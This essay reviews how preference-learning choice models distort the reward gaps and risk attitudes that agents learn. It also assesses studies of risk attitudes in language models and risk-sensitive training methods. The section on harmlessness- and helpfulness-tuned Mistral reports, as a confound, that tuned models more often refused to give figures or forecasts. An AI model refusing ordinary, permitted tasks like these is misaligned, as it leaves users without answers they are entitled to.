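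Whitfill and Slocum also assume that utility is linear in money, so that a person's total utility is the reward of the response plus the money she keeps. Suppose instead that an annotator has $100 and her utility for money is the square root of the amount. She would pay $19 for an improvement worth 1 unit, because that takes her from √100 = 10 to √81 = 9. For an improvement worth 5 units, she would pay $75, only about four times as much. For one worth 1,000 units, she would still pay only $100, because that is all she has. Payments therefore understate the largest gaps, including the gap between an adequate result and a catastrophe.

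Even if we know exactly how much annotators would pay for better responses, we can't infer their attitudes to risk. Suppose an annotator would pay $1 to move from response A to B and another $1 to move from B to C. The fitted rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so an agent that maximizes expected reward is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. But the annotator may insist on a 75% chance of C, with A otherwise, before she gives up B. This is consistent with her payments, because each was for a certain improvement. She may simply dislike gambling, as Buchak's character Bob does.

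We could rule this out by assuming that reward plus money is her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, but then she would have to be risk-neutral about money, and few people are. If she isn't, payments can still show which improvements matter most when a model will answer thousands of everyday prompts, but they are a poor guide to how large a chance of disaster she would accept. As future work, Whitfill and Slocum suggest inferring utilities from choices between lotteries.

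### Signs of strength in existing data

Prices take extra effort to collect, so Kaufmann and colleagues use signals that a dataset may already contain, such as how quickly an annotator answered. Their method, ResponseRank, has four steps:

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal has the same meaning throughout each group. For response times, a group might contain one annotator's answers, because some people read faster than others.
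2. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest signal, for example from the fastest answer to the slowest.
3. Add a dummy entry with a strength of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to reproduce the rankings, using the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one as the strength of each comparison.

The probability of a ranking comes from applying the Boltzmann formula repeatedly, first to pick the strongest entry from the whole group, then to pick the next from those that remain. If a group contains only one comparison, the only other entry is the dummy, and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, exp(s)/[exp(s) + 1], where s is the difference in scores.

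With more comparisons, the order of response times affects the scores. Suppose an annotator answers one question in two seconds and another in eight. If the score gap is 1 for both answers, the ranking has a probability of 31%. If the gap is 1.5 for the fast answer and 0.5 for the slow one, the probability rises to 39%, so training widens the difference between the gaps. ResponseRank uses only the order of the times, which makes it robust to an annotator leaving her desk for ten minutes.

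Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated choices with known utilities. They measured the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the utility gaps, ignoring their signs, where 0 means the model has learned nothing about strength of preference and 1 is ideal. ResponseRank recovered the gaps better than the Bradley-Terry model and matched its performance with 61–83% of the data. But the simulation made response times depend on utility gaps, so it couldn't test whether real response times do.

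On MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowd workers, the outcome depended on the signal. The outside test was RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model prefers better responses:

- Agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model.
- Annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.
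- Response times did poorly, perhaps because the workers also had to fill in reasons and ratings for each answer.

Agreement among annotators, the successful signal, is the least useful for measuring strength of preference. It is a choice frequency, so it too depends on how easy a difference is to see. Response times can mislead in the same way, since people spot a spelling error quickly and need longer to find a more serious security hole in a program. RewardBench 2 can't detect these errors, because it tests only the order of the scores.

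Kaufmann and colleagues also trained agents on simulated control tasks, using the true difference in return as the signal. The agents' behaviour generally improved, but many of the changes were within the margin of error.

### Measuring utility with gambles

As with the traveller and her three cities, we can place an outcome on a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale by finding the gamble that a person considers exactly as good. Suppose she can have an adequate result for certain, or a gamble that leads to a catastrophe with probability q and an excellent result otherwise. If she is indifferent, the two options have the same expected utility, so

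[u(adequate) − u(catastrophic)] / [u(excellent) − u(adequate)] = (1 − q)/q

If she is indifferent at q = 0.1%, the first gap is 999 times the second. In the earlier example, where annotators chose the adequate result over the catastrophe 99% of the time, this ratio was only 2.1 under the Bradley-Terry model.

People's answers will be noisy here too. We can use the Boltzmann model to see what they might look like if she chooses an excellent result over an adequate one 90% of the time:

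| Chance of catastrophe in the gamble | How often she refuses the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 0.05% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.2% | 90% |
| 0.3% | 98.8% |

A designer can discover that a catastrophe is terrible by varying q until the person chooses each option about half the time, without having to measure a choice rate of 99.9999%. This 50% point is the same for any S-shaped curve that gives equally good options equal chances, so it doesn't depend on the logistic formula or on β. If 2% of the answers are random clicks, every other rate moves slightly towards 50%, but the 50% point stays where it is.

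A similar question could work for text. An annotator might choose between an assistant that always gives an adequate answer and one that gives an excellent answer 999 times in 1,000 and a dangerous answer once. But she has to imagine all three answers and understand how a 0.1% chance differs from a 0.2% chance. Small errors in q, the chance of a dangerous answer at which she is indifferent between the two assistants, matter because halving q doubles how bad we infer that answer to be.

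### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

Finding an exact point of indifference for every outcome takes many questions. Economists often save effort by assuming a family of utility functions with one unknown parameter, then estimating it from many choices between gambles. A common family for sums of money x is

u(x) = (1 − exp(−ax))/a

The parameter a is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, which in this family is the same at every level of wealth. Economists predict choices by putting expected utility into the logit, or Boltzmann, formula.

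A person's chance of choosing the safer option should increase with a, but in this model it may not. Take a choice between a sure $60 and an even chance of $50 or $100, with β = 1:

| a | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Log-odds of choosing the sure $60 | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $62.3 | −0.1075 | 47.3% |
| 0.1 | $56.9 | +0.0091 | 50.2% |
| 0.2 | $53.5 | +0.0001 | 50.002% |

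The person with a = 0.2 values the gamble least, since she would give it up for as little as $53.50. Yet the model predicts that she takes it more often than the person with a = 0.1.

This happens because a curved utility function gives large sums nearly the same utility. Apesteguia and Ballester (2014) explain in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion* that greater curvature shrinks the utility difference between the gambles, which makes the choice look closer to random. When a is 0.2, the utilities of $50 and $100 differ by only 0.0002, but the noise is as large as before. Here too, a value of β means nothing until we fix the scale of utility. The formula for u fixes it by setting the slope at zero to 1, which is arbitrary and has little to do with how people feel about $50 or $100.

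With β fixed at 1, the predicted chance of choosing the sure $60 over the other option peaks at 50.3%, near a = 0.08. If a cautious person takes the sure money nine times out of ten, a designer who fixes β at 1 will therefore estimate a at about 0.08, however cautious the person really is. Two different values of a can also fit the same data equally well, because the model predicts a rate of 50.2% at both a = 0.071 and a = 0.1.

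*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows that this problem extends beyond one example. When people below some level of risk aversion prefer the riskier of two gambles and people above it prefer the safer one, the predicted chance of taking the riskier gamble always rises with risk aversion once risk aversion is high enough. This holds for the family above and another common family, with any independent, identically distributed noise added to expected utilities, not just Gumbel noise. Larger payoffs make the problem worse by lowering the level of risk aversion where the predictions go wrong towards the level where people are indifferent between the gambles.

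Apesteguia and Ballester also looked for the effect in data from 253 people in Denmark, using the other family of utility functions. Its parameter is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient multiplied by the sum of money. The standard model estimated it at 0.66, and a model without the problem estimated it at 0.75. The gap was largest among the most risk-averse people, as the theory predicts, with estimates of 1.46 and 1.87. Nobody knows these people's true coefficients, so the comparison shows that the choice of model affects the estimate, but not which estimate is right. In the abstract of the version published in 2018, they write only that the standard models "could yield biased estimations".

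### Moving the noise

Apesteguia and Ballester's remedy is the random parameter model, which puts the noise in the person's risk aversion, a, instead of in the utilities. Her a varies a little from choice to choice, and she picks whichever option is better for its current value. In the example, the sure $60 is better whenever a is above 0.066. The higher her average a, the more often it is above this threshold, and the more likely she is to choose the sure money.

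Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, had proposed a different remedy, called contextual utility. It keeps the noise in the utilities but divides each utility difference by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes on offer. In this example, the $50 and the $100 are always 1 unit apart, however curved the utility function is.

Another option is to compare certainty equivalents, so that the noise is in dollars. The table shows all three remedies, with noise levels that illustrate the pattern:

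| a | Noise in expected utility | Noise in a | Contextual utility | Noise in certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47.3% | 42% | 41% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 67% | 66% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 50.002% | 94% | 86% | 66% |

Each remedy has a weakness. The random parameter model gives zero probability to choosing an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion, so it can't explain even a single misclick of that kind unless the designer also allows for slips. Contextual utility can still go wrong when the gambles have more than three possible outcomes. Certainty equivalents work when one option is a sure amount, but they can fail when both options are risky.

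Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, reply that Apesteguia and Ballester demand too much. In their example, both gambles pay 4 at worst and differ only in that where one pays 10, the other pays 9 or 12 with equal probability. Under the family above, a person with a = 0.48 is indifferent. As a rises, her preference for the safer gamble strengthens until a reaches 0.65, then weakens. An extremely cautious person cares only about the worst outcome, which is the same in both gambles, so she is almost indifferent again. It would be reasonable for her choices to become more random, so a model that predicts this isn't necessarily faulty.

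Keffert and Schweizer therefore require the chance of choosing the safer gamble to rise with risk aversion only when the strength of preference also rises. They measure strength by the amount of money someone would have to add to the worse gamble to make the two equally good. This strength always rises with risk aversion when one option is a sure amount, so the standard logit model still fails in the $60 example. Their own model adds noise to this amount of money, which for the family above is the same as comparing certainty equivalents.

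They also find that the standard model distorts estimates of risk aversion less if each person can have her own noise level. When they refitted the Danish data with one noise level for everyone, the model squeezed its estimates of individual risk aversion into a narrow range. With separate noise levels, most estimates agreed with those of the better models. In reward learning, designers usually set β to 1 for everyone. If they added gambles to an ordinary preference dataset and fitted a single β, they could underestimate how cautious the most cautious annotators are.

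### People who weight probabilities and fear losses

Everyone in these models maximises expected utility, apart from noise. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes people who don't. They judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, and dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In the 1992 version of the theory, the weight of a probability p is

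w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at about 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and found that losses counted about 2.25 times as much as gains.

Weighting like this distorts any utility that a designer measures with gambles. Suppose a person values money in a straight line but weights probabilities by this formula. We ask what sure amount is as good as various chances of winning $100, and call the utility of nothing 0 and that of $100 1:

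| Chance of $100 | Sure amount she finds as good | Utility of that amount if she maximised expected utility | Her actual value for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $19 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 50% | $42 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 90% | $71 | 0.9 | 0.71 |

The designer infers an S-shaped utility function that the person doesn't have. An agent with those utilities would give up a sure $19 for a 25% chance of $42, because 0.25 × 0.5 is more than 0.1. The person would value that chance at only about $12.

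The distortion is greatest for rare disasters. The person who accepted at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe seemed to value catastrophe 999 times as far below the adequate result as the excellent result was above it. But under the 1992 estimates she treats a 0.1% chance of loss as if it were 0.84%, and correcting for this reduces the ratio to about 116. Removing the extra weight on losses as well reduces it to about 52. An agent that maximised expected utility with a ratio of 52 would accept a 1.9% chance of catastrophe, 19 times the limit she stated.

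Whether the designer should make these corrections depends on whether she regards probability weighting and loss aversion as mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong's result implies that she can't tell from the person's choices whether they are. If she is unsure, keeping the stated limit of 0.1% is more cautious, because the corrected agent could take risks that the person has explicitly refused.

It is possible to measure utility without knowing how someone weights probabilities. In 1996, the decision theorists Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed comparing gambles that use the same probabilities throughout. Suppose a person finds these two gambles equally good:

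- heads pays $120 and tails pays $10
- heads pays $100 and tails pays $20

The gain from $100 to $120 on heads then exactly offsets the loss from $20 to $10 on tails. If w is the weight she gives to heads,

w × [u(120) − u(100)] = (1 − w) × [u(20) − u(10)]

We then replace the $100 with $120 and find what the first gamble must pay on heads for the two gambles to be equally good again. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so if the answer is $145, the step from $120 to $145 must be worth as much as the step from $100 to $120. This holds for any weight w, because w cancels. The method resembles Suppes and Winet's question about household appliances, where people also compare one exchange with another. But it separates utility from probability weighting without showing how an agent should combine them.

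People's choices between gambles can also depend on which other gambles are offered. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues describe how adding an inferior version of one option can make that option more popular, a pattern that also occurs with risky choices. Their model explains this by assuming that people have stable utilities but perceive them with noise, and so also rely on noisy comparisons of the options' individual features. One version of the model predicted real choices better than the Bradley-Terry model on all four datasets they tested. Designers measuring attitudes to risk can avoid this particular effect by offering only two gambles at a time.

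### Learning attitudes to risk from behaviour

Some researchers have built these ideas into inverse reinforcement learning, so that an agent can learn attitudes to risk from demonstrations instead of questionnaires. In a method introduced in 2017, Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues model a cautious person as someone who considers a set of possible probabilities for each event and judges an action by the worst average outcome those probabilities give. She is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true probabilities, and cares only about the worst outcome if it contains every possible probability.

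Each choice narrows down what the set could be. Suppose a driver knows that overtaking gains her 10 units 90% of the time and costs her 40 units otherwise. The average is +5, but she stays in her lane. Overtaking would average zero if the chance of the loss were 20%, so her set must include a chance of at least 20%. If she overtakes when the loss is only 20 units, her set can't include a chance above one third. When the designer doesn't know the losses, the method estimates them together with the set.

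Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on people playing a simulated driving game and found that it captured their behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did. The method covers attitudes from risk-neutral to extremely cautious, so it can't represent someone who buys lottery tickets because she overweights a small chance of winning.

Lillian Ratliff and Eric Mazumdar's method, also from 2017, can represent people who seek risk in some situations and avoid it in others. It models a person who learns by trial and error and applies a curve like that of prospect theory to the difference between what she expected and what she got. A disappointment can affect her more than an equally large pleasant surprise. She still chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, but the values in the exponent include her attitude to risk. The method adjusts the curve until the predicted actions match the observed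 ones. Ratliff and Mazumdar demonstrated it on a gridworld and on a model of ride-sharing passengers built from a company's data on prices and travel times.

These methods have more unknowns than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so they need more varied behaviour. Suppose a driver overtakes for a gain of 10 only if the chance of an accident is below 10%. She might regard an accident as a loss of 90 and weigh probabilities correctly, or regard it as a loss of 40 and double every small probability. Both explanations fit her behaviour equally well, and more demonstrations with the same gain won't distinguish them.

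If the gain rises to 30, the first explanation predicts that the driver will accept a chance of up to 25%, and the second predicts 21%. A designer could tell them apart by measuring that threshold precisely, but only if her choices are consistent enough and the designer is considering the right explanations.

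## Do language models trained on preferences show changed attitudes to risk?

The examples so far used imaginary or simulated agents. Researchers have also asked real language models about gambles, and some report that training makes the models more cautious. But a model can become more cautious for many reasons unrelated to the Boltzmann choice model.

### Tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

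Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 language models on five tasks and asked each question 100 times. (The 2024 version, *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, covered 30 models.) Two tasks asked the model to describe its own attitude to risk. The other three asked for choices about imaginary money:

- how much of $10 to bet, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much
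- which of six options to take, from a sure 28 (option A) to a coin flip for 2 or 70 (option F)
- how much to invest in a stock-market fund instead of a Treasury bond, on a scale from 0 to 10

They then further trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open model, on up to 178 example questions with harmless, helpful or honest answers. One version learned from all three kinds of example.

| Task | Original | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
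|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls itself risk-averse, out of 100 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rates its willingness to take risks, 0–10 | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Bets out of $10 | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Chooses among six options, 1 safest | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Invests in shares, 0–10 | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three was more cautious on every task. It bet nothing in any trial, whether it had $100 or $1,000 to bet. Results for the other versions were mixed. The helpful version called itself risk-averse every time, yet it rated itself more willing to take risks than the original did and put more money into shares.

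The Boltzmann model can't have caused these changes, because Ouyang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They didn't fit a reward to comparisons, so there were no estimates of reward gaps that could be wrong.

The content of the examples is a more likely cause. In one, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines. A model that learns to decline dangerous requests may also decline more bets. Ouyang and colleagues point out that only the harmlessness examples contain the word "risk", although the helpful and honest versions changed too. This makes a simple word association unlikely, but the examples could still teach general caution.

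Some of the answers may not reflect an attitude to risk at all. Three of the tuned versions chose option B, the second safest, in all 100 trials. The honest version and the version trained on all three qualities still always chose B when told to be risk-loving, and also when told to be risk-averse, although option A was safer. Ouyang and colleagues see the failure to follow risk-loving prompts as evidence of lasting risk aversion, but the models may just have learned to answer "B". Changing the order of the options would show which explanation is right. The harmless version did follow instructions on the $10 bet, staking $9.00 on average when told to be risk-loving and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse.

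The wording of the bet is also ambiguous. If the winnings come on top of the returned stake, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral agent should bet everything. If the payout includes the stake, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and the agent should bet nothing. Training might have changed which way the model read the question. Training also seems to have damaged some of Mistral's other abilities. The version trained on all three fell from 70% to 17% on a test of recognising sentiment and from 33% to 10% on riddles.

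Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other models, including GPT-4o, using 500 trials for each. Across the five models, a rise of 10 percentage points in a model's score on ethics questions went with a bet $0.81 smaller and an investment score 0.26 lower. These estimates are less precise than the thousands of trials suggest, because the trials come from only five pairs of models. Refusals add some uncertainty, since the tuned models were more reluctant to name a figure. The analysis of the bet has 369 fewer answers than the 2,500 trials.

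Refusals could also explain part of a result that the paper presents as evidence of practical harm. The Mistral versions read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predicted changes in capital spending on a scale from −1 to 1. The average prediction was 0.124 for the original and 0.001 for the version trained on all three. Both "no change" and "no information is provided" count as zero, so declining to make a forecast scores the same as predicting flat spending.

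### Base models and tuned models

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared six small models that developers had already trained in different ways. They gave each model a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which a score of 18 or less means low tolerance and 33 or more means high tolerance. They gave the test with a neutral prompt, then asked the model to answer as a cautious or an aggressive investor.

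They also had the models choose between pairs of lotteries, and fitted several families of utility functions to their choices with the logit formula. The last column below gives the share of held-out choices that the best function predicted correctly. Guessing would get about 50%.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Cautious role | Aggressive role | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 70% |
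| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 60% |

The instruction-tuned versions scored slightly lower than their base models on the neutral prompt, by 2.1 points for Llama and 4.2 for Qwen. But each tuned model scored more than 27 points higher when it was prompted to play an aggressive investor instead of a cautious one.

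Wang and colleagues conclude that utility functions describe instruction-tuned models fairly well, and pre-trained and RLHF-aligned models less well. It isn't clear which models they count as RLHF-aligned. By elimination, the RLHF-aligned models should be the last two in the table, but the paper describes one as an instruction-tuned specialist in mathematics and the other as a distilled reasoning model. It also describes the Qwen model in the instruction-tuned group as trained to align with human preferences.

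The lottery results also don't show that tuning made Qwen more cautious. The family with constant relative risk aversion fit both versions best, with an estimated coefficient of 0.66 for the base model and 0.56 for the tuned one. That would make the tuned model slightly less risk-averse, the opposite of the questionnaire result, but the estimate for the base model is very uncertain. The paper may also contain a copying error, because it gives the two Qwen models identical accuracies for six of the seven families it lists.

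Bradley-Terry fitting could explain part of the difference between base and tuned models, if the developers used it. But tuning also adds training content and changes how well a model follows instructions, and Wang and colleagues used different prompts for the two kinds of model. Their comparison can't separate these causes.

### Attitudes that come from a persona

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, studied whether models can act on behalf of particular people. Another model wrote 400 descriptions of people, half men and half women. Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct then answered questions about each person or as that person, always giving their most likely answer instead of a randomly sampled one.

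Llama classified 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving, while OLMo classified 66% of the men and 4.5% of the women that way. When the models divided $10 between shares and bonds, Llama invested an average of $6.33 in shares when playing men and $5.11 when playing women. The difference almost disappeared in a harder task, where the models compared gambles with a series of sure amounts. Liu and colleagues fitted prospect theory's value function to these answers, in which a gain of x dollars is worth x to the power α. For Llama, α was 1.22 for both men and women, and for OLMo it was 1.01.

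An α of 1.22 means that Llama sought risk. Leaving probability weighting aside, it valued an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $57. But the study can't show whether preference training caused this, because it measured the personas' attitudes and didn't compare the models with their earlier versions. The first two tasks suggest that a model's apparent attitude to risk depends heavily on the persona in the prompt. In those tasks, the models may have been repeating stereotypes about men and women.

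### Measurements from 2026

More recent studies have tested much stronger models. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the same three tasks as 100 people. The tasks were steering a drone, assigning urgency to patients and investing money. In each trial, the model rated how risky the situation was and then chose one of five actions. The study compared attitudes by how bold an action each model chose at a given level of reported risk, using 100 trials per model with randomised conditions.

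Five of the six models kept the same order from boldest to most cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models' attitudes varied less than people's did. The method relies on the models' own ratings of risk, so a model that rates every situation as very risky but acts like the others will appear bold.

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker. Each played against copies of itself in 30 sessions of 100 hands. The most cautious models chose to enter about 18% of hands, while GPT-5.4 entered the most, about 45%. When the minimum bet rose from 10 chips to 200, most models entered fewer hands, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

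A risk-neutral player also folds a hand that she expects to lose, so entering few hands doesn't necessarily show risk aversion. At tables with six different models, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini won 8%, so the models may have differed in their judgement of the cards as well as in their attitude to risk.

Both studies suggest that current models differ from each other in fairly stable ways. Neither can show that preference training caused these differences, because both tested finished models, whose developers used different data and several stages of training. Sun and colleagues mention human feedback only as part of a hypothesis about where the attitudes come from.

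### Choices about money and risks with reward

These studies measure choices about money, poker chips, drones or patients, but the distortion predicted for a Boltzmann fit is in attitudes to risk over reward. Suppose a reward model gives a reward of 2 to "I would invest $3" and 1 to "I would invest $10". A policy that maximises expected reward will always give the first answer. That answer sounds risk-averse, but both rewards are certain, so it doesn't show how the policy treats risk over reward.

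The same policy may take risks with its reward when it answers a factual question. Suppose that admitting uncertainty earns a reward of 1, a correct guess earns 3 and a wrong guess earns 0. If the policy has an even chance of being right, guessing earns 1.5 on average, so it guesses. A model could therefore turn down every bet in a questionnaire and still be risk-neutral in reward.

Poker chips aren't the model's reward either, unless its developers trained it on poker winnings. To measure how a model treats risks to its reward, researchers need to know the reward function it was trained on and offer it actions with uncertain rewards.

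### An experiment that would isolate the effect

An experiment could test the choice model directly by keeping people's preferences the same and changing only the noise in their answers:

1. Give a set of outcomes known utilities, and have several groups of simulated annotators compare pairs of certain outcomes. Every group has the same utilities and sees the same pairs, but each has a different kind of noise.
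2. Fit a Bradley-Terry reward to each group's answers, then train a copy of the same starting model on each reward, with the same KL penalty weight η.
3. Let the trained models choose between actions with uncertain results, such as a tool that always produces one outcome and a tool that produces a better or worse one with stated probabilities. Train on some probabilities and test on others.
4. Compare the models' choices with the right answers, which follow from the known utilities.
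5. Repeat the fit with the correct noise model for each group. If the errors disappear, the wrong choice model caused them.

All the models would learn about the same outcomes from the same texts, so cautious wording and examples of refusals couldn't explain a difference between them. Another copy, trained on the true utilities, would show how much of the attitude to risk comes from the starting model and the KL penalty.

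The traveller from the first section illustrates what to expect. Her utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 3 and 4, so she should give up Bangkok for a lottery between the other two only if the chance of Cardiff is above 75%. Suppose the annotators share her utilities and compare only Amsterdam with Bangkok and Bangkok with Cardiff:

| Noise in the answers | Bangkok beats Amsterdam | Cardiff beats Bangkok | Chance of Cardiff the agent requires |
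|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 1 | 95% | 73% | 75% |
| Normal | 97% | 73% | 77% |
| Logistic, with 10% random clicks | 91% | 71% | 72% |
| Logistic, three times as wide for Amsterdam and Bangkok | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Logistic, three times as wide for Bangkok and Cardiff | 95% | 58% | 90% |

The shape of the noise and the random clicks have little effect here, so detecting it would take many test lotteries. Noise that differs between pairs has a much bigger effect. An agent trained on the fourth group's answers would wrongly accept a 60% chance of Cardiff, and one trained on the fifth group's would wrongly refuse an 85% chance. The error can go in either direction, so finding that tuned models are more cautious wouldn't by itself support the prediction.

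None of the five studies runs this experiment, but a second experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest. They used six known utility functions to label choices between lotteries, trained the six models on the labels by direct preference optimisation, and tested them on new lotteries. The models' choices matched the labels 85–98% of the time. This shows that the method can teach a model which gambles to take when the training examples are gambles, but ordinary preference data don't contain gambles.

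Wang and colleagues also didn't vary the noise. In the main text, they say they generated the labels with logistic noise, as direct preference optimisation assumes, but in the appendix they describe the preferred answer as the option with the higher utility. Neither version includes a group whose noise differs from pair to pair, the case with the largest predicted errors in the table.

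## Can an agent be trained to a chosen attitude to risk?

Wang and colleagues taught models which gambles to take by training them on examples of gambles. Another approach keeps an ordinary fitted reward but has the agent maximise a risk measure instead of the average reward. A risk measure is a formula that turns a distribution of rewards into a single number, and it can give bad results extra weight.

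### Risk measures

Suppose an action earns a reward of 10 with a probability of 90% and nothing otherwise. Its average reward is 9. Three common risk measures value it differently:

- The 20% quantile is the reward one fifth of the way up when we sort the possible results from worst to best. Only the worst tenth are zeros, so it is 10.
- Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst results. At the 20% level, half of the worst fifth are zeros and half are tens, so it is 5.
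- Entropic risk is −(1/a) ln E[exp(−aR)], where R is the reward and a sets how cautious the agent is. With a = 0.5 it is 4.5.

If the alternative is a sure reward of 6, an agent that maximises the average or the 20% quantile takes the action, while one that maximises CVaR or entropic risk at these settings takes the sure reward.

Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent for an exponential utility with an Arrow-Pratt coefficient of a. The same formula made trajectory-weighted agents too optimistic, but here τ = −1/a, so disasters, rather than lucky successes, count for more than their probability. Entropic risk is close to the average result when a is near zero and close to the worst possible result when a is very large.

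### Errors carried over from the fitted reward

A quantile picks out one result by its rank, such as the result one fifth of the way up from the worst. If we change the rewards without changing their order, that result stays the same, so an agent that maximizes the quantile makes the same choices. CVaR and entropic risk combine several rewards, so they depend on the gaps between rewards, which a Boltzmann model can get wrong.

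The earlier example with a catastrophic, an adequate and an excellent result shows the effect. Annotators chose the excellent result over the adequate one 90% of the time, and chose the catastrophic result over the adequate one only by accident. The table shows the highest chance of catastrophe an agent accepts when it gambles on the excellent result instead of taking the adequate one for certain.

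| What the agent maximises | Annotators slip once in 100 | Annotators slip once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 32% | 24% |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Entropic risk, a = 1.5 | 0.10% | 0.003% |
| 10% quantile | 10% | 10% |

The annotators' opinion of the catastrophe is the same in both columns. An agent that maximises CVaR at the 10% level acts like one that maximises the average but thinks the catastrophe is ten times as likely, so its limit is 3.2% or 2.4% instead of 32% or 24%. Entropic risk makes the error bigger. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, exp(−R) turns a reward gap back into odds, and a = 1.5 raises those odds to the power 1.5, so making slips ten times rarer lowers the agent's limit by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32.

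The quantile avoids this problem but has others. It doesn't depend on how bad the results below it are, so the agent in the last row would accept a 9% chance of catastrophe as readily as a 9% chance of a spelling error. It also requires the learned reward to rank results correctly, and unequal noise or pooled votes can change that ranking. If the reward is a sum over many steps, rescaling the reward for each step can also change the ranking of the totals.

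A designer who knows that a person accepts at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can match this limit by setting the CVaR level to about 0.3%. But she can only learn the limit by asking about a particular gamble, and the setting may be wrong for others. For example, suppose the choice is between a certain result that is barely better than adequate and a gamble with a 99% chance of an excellent result and a 1% chance of an adequate one. The person would take the gamble without hesitation, but an agent that considers only the worst 0.3% of results would refuse it.

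### Risk-aware training methods

Zhao and colleagues' RA-PbRL (2024) learns from comparisons between trajectories and applies quantile-based risk measures, including CVaR, to the agent's reward. Its static version applies the measure once, to the total reward, while its nested version applies it at every step to the rewards that may follow. Suppose each of two steps earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the measure averages the worst half of outcomes. The static value is 0.5, because the worst half of the totals consists of zeros and ones in equal numbers. The nested value is 0, because the worst half of outcomes at each step is 0.

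Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero as it gathers experience. They assume that people choose according to the method's choice model. If people choose differently, the agent may learn to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a reward in which the gaps between outcomes are the wrong size.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) aims to improve a model's responses to difficult prompts. On the prompts with the lowest rewards, its model earned a higher average reward than ordinary RLHF and the other baselines. But with a Bradley-Terry reward, it is hard to say which prompts have the lowest rewards, because adding a constant to the rewards of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences between them, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

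The same constants cause trouble for *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, which reshapes the reward before averaging it. The method had separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in the main experiment it changed only the harmlessness score h. It doubled scores below zero and replaced scores above zero with ln(h + 1). We can see what this does to two responses to the same prompt:

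| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Ordinary total | Transformed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 5 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Response 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Response 1, with 3 added to harmlessness | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Response 2, with 3 added to harmlessness | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The transformation ranks the safer response first, as intended. But adding 3 to every harmlessness score for this prompt puts the more harmful response first again, even though it changes none of the predicted comparisons. The threshold at zero is therefore arbitrary unless something other than comparisons sets the zero point.

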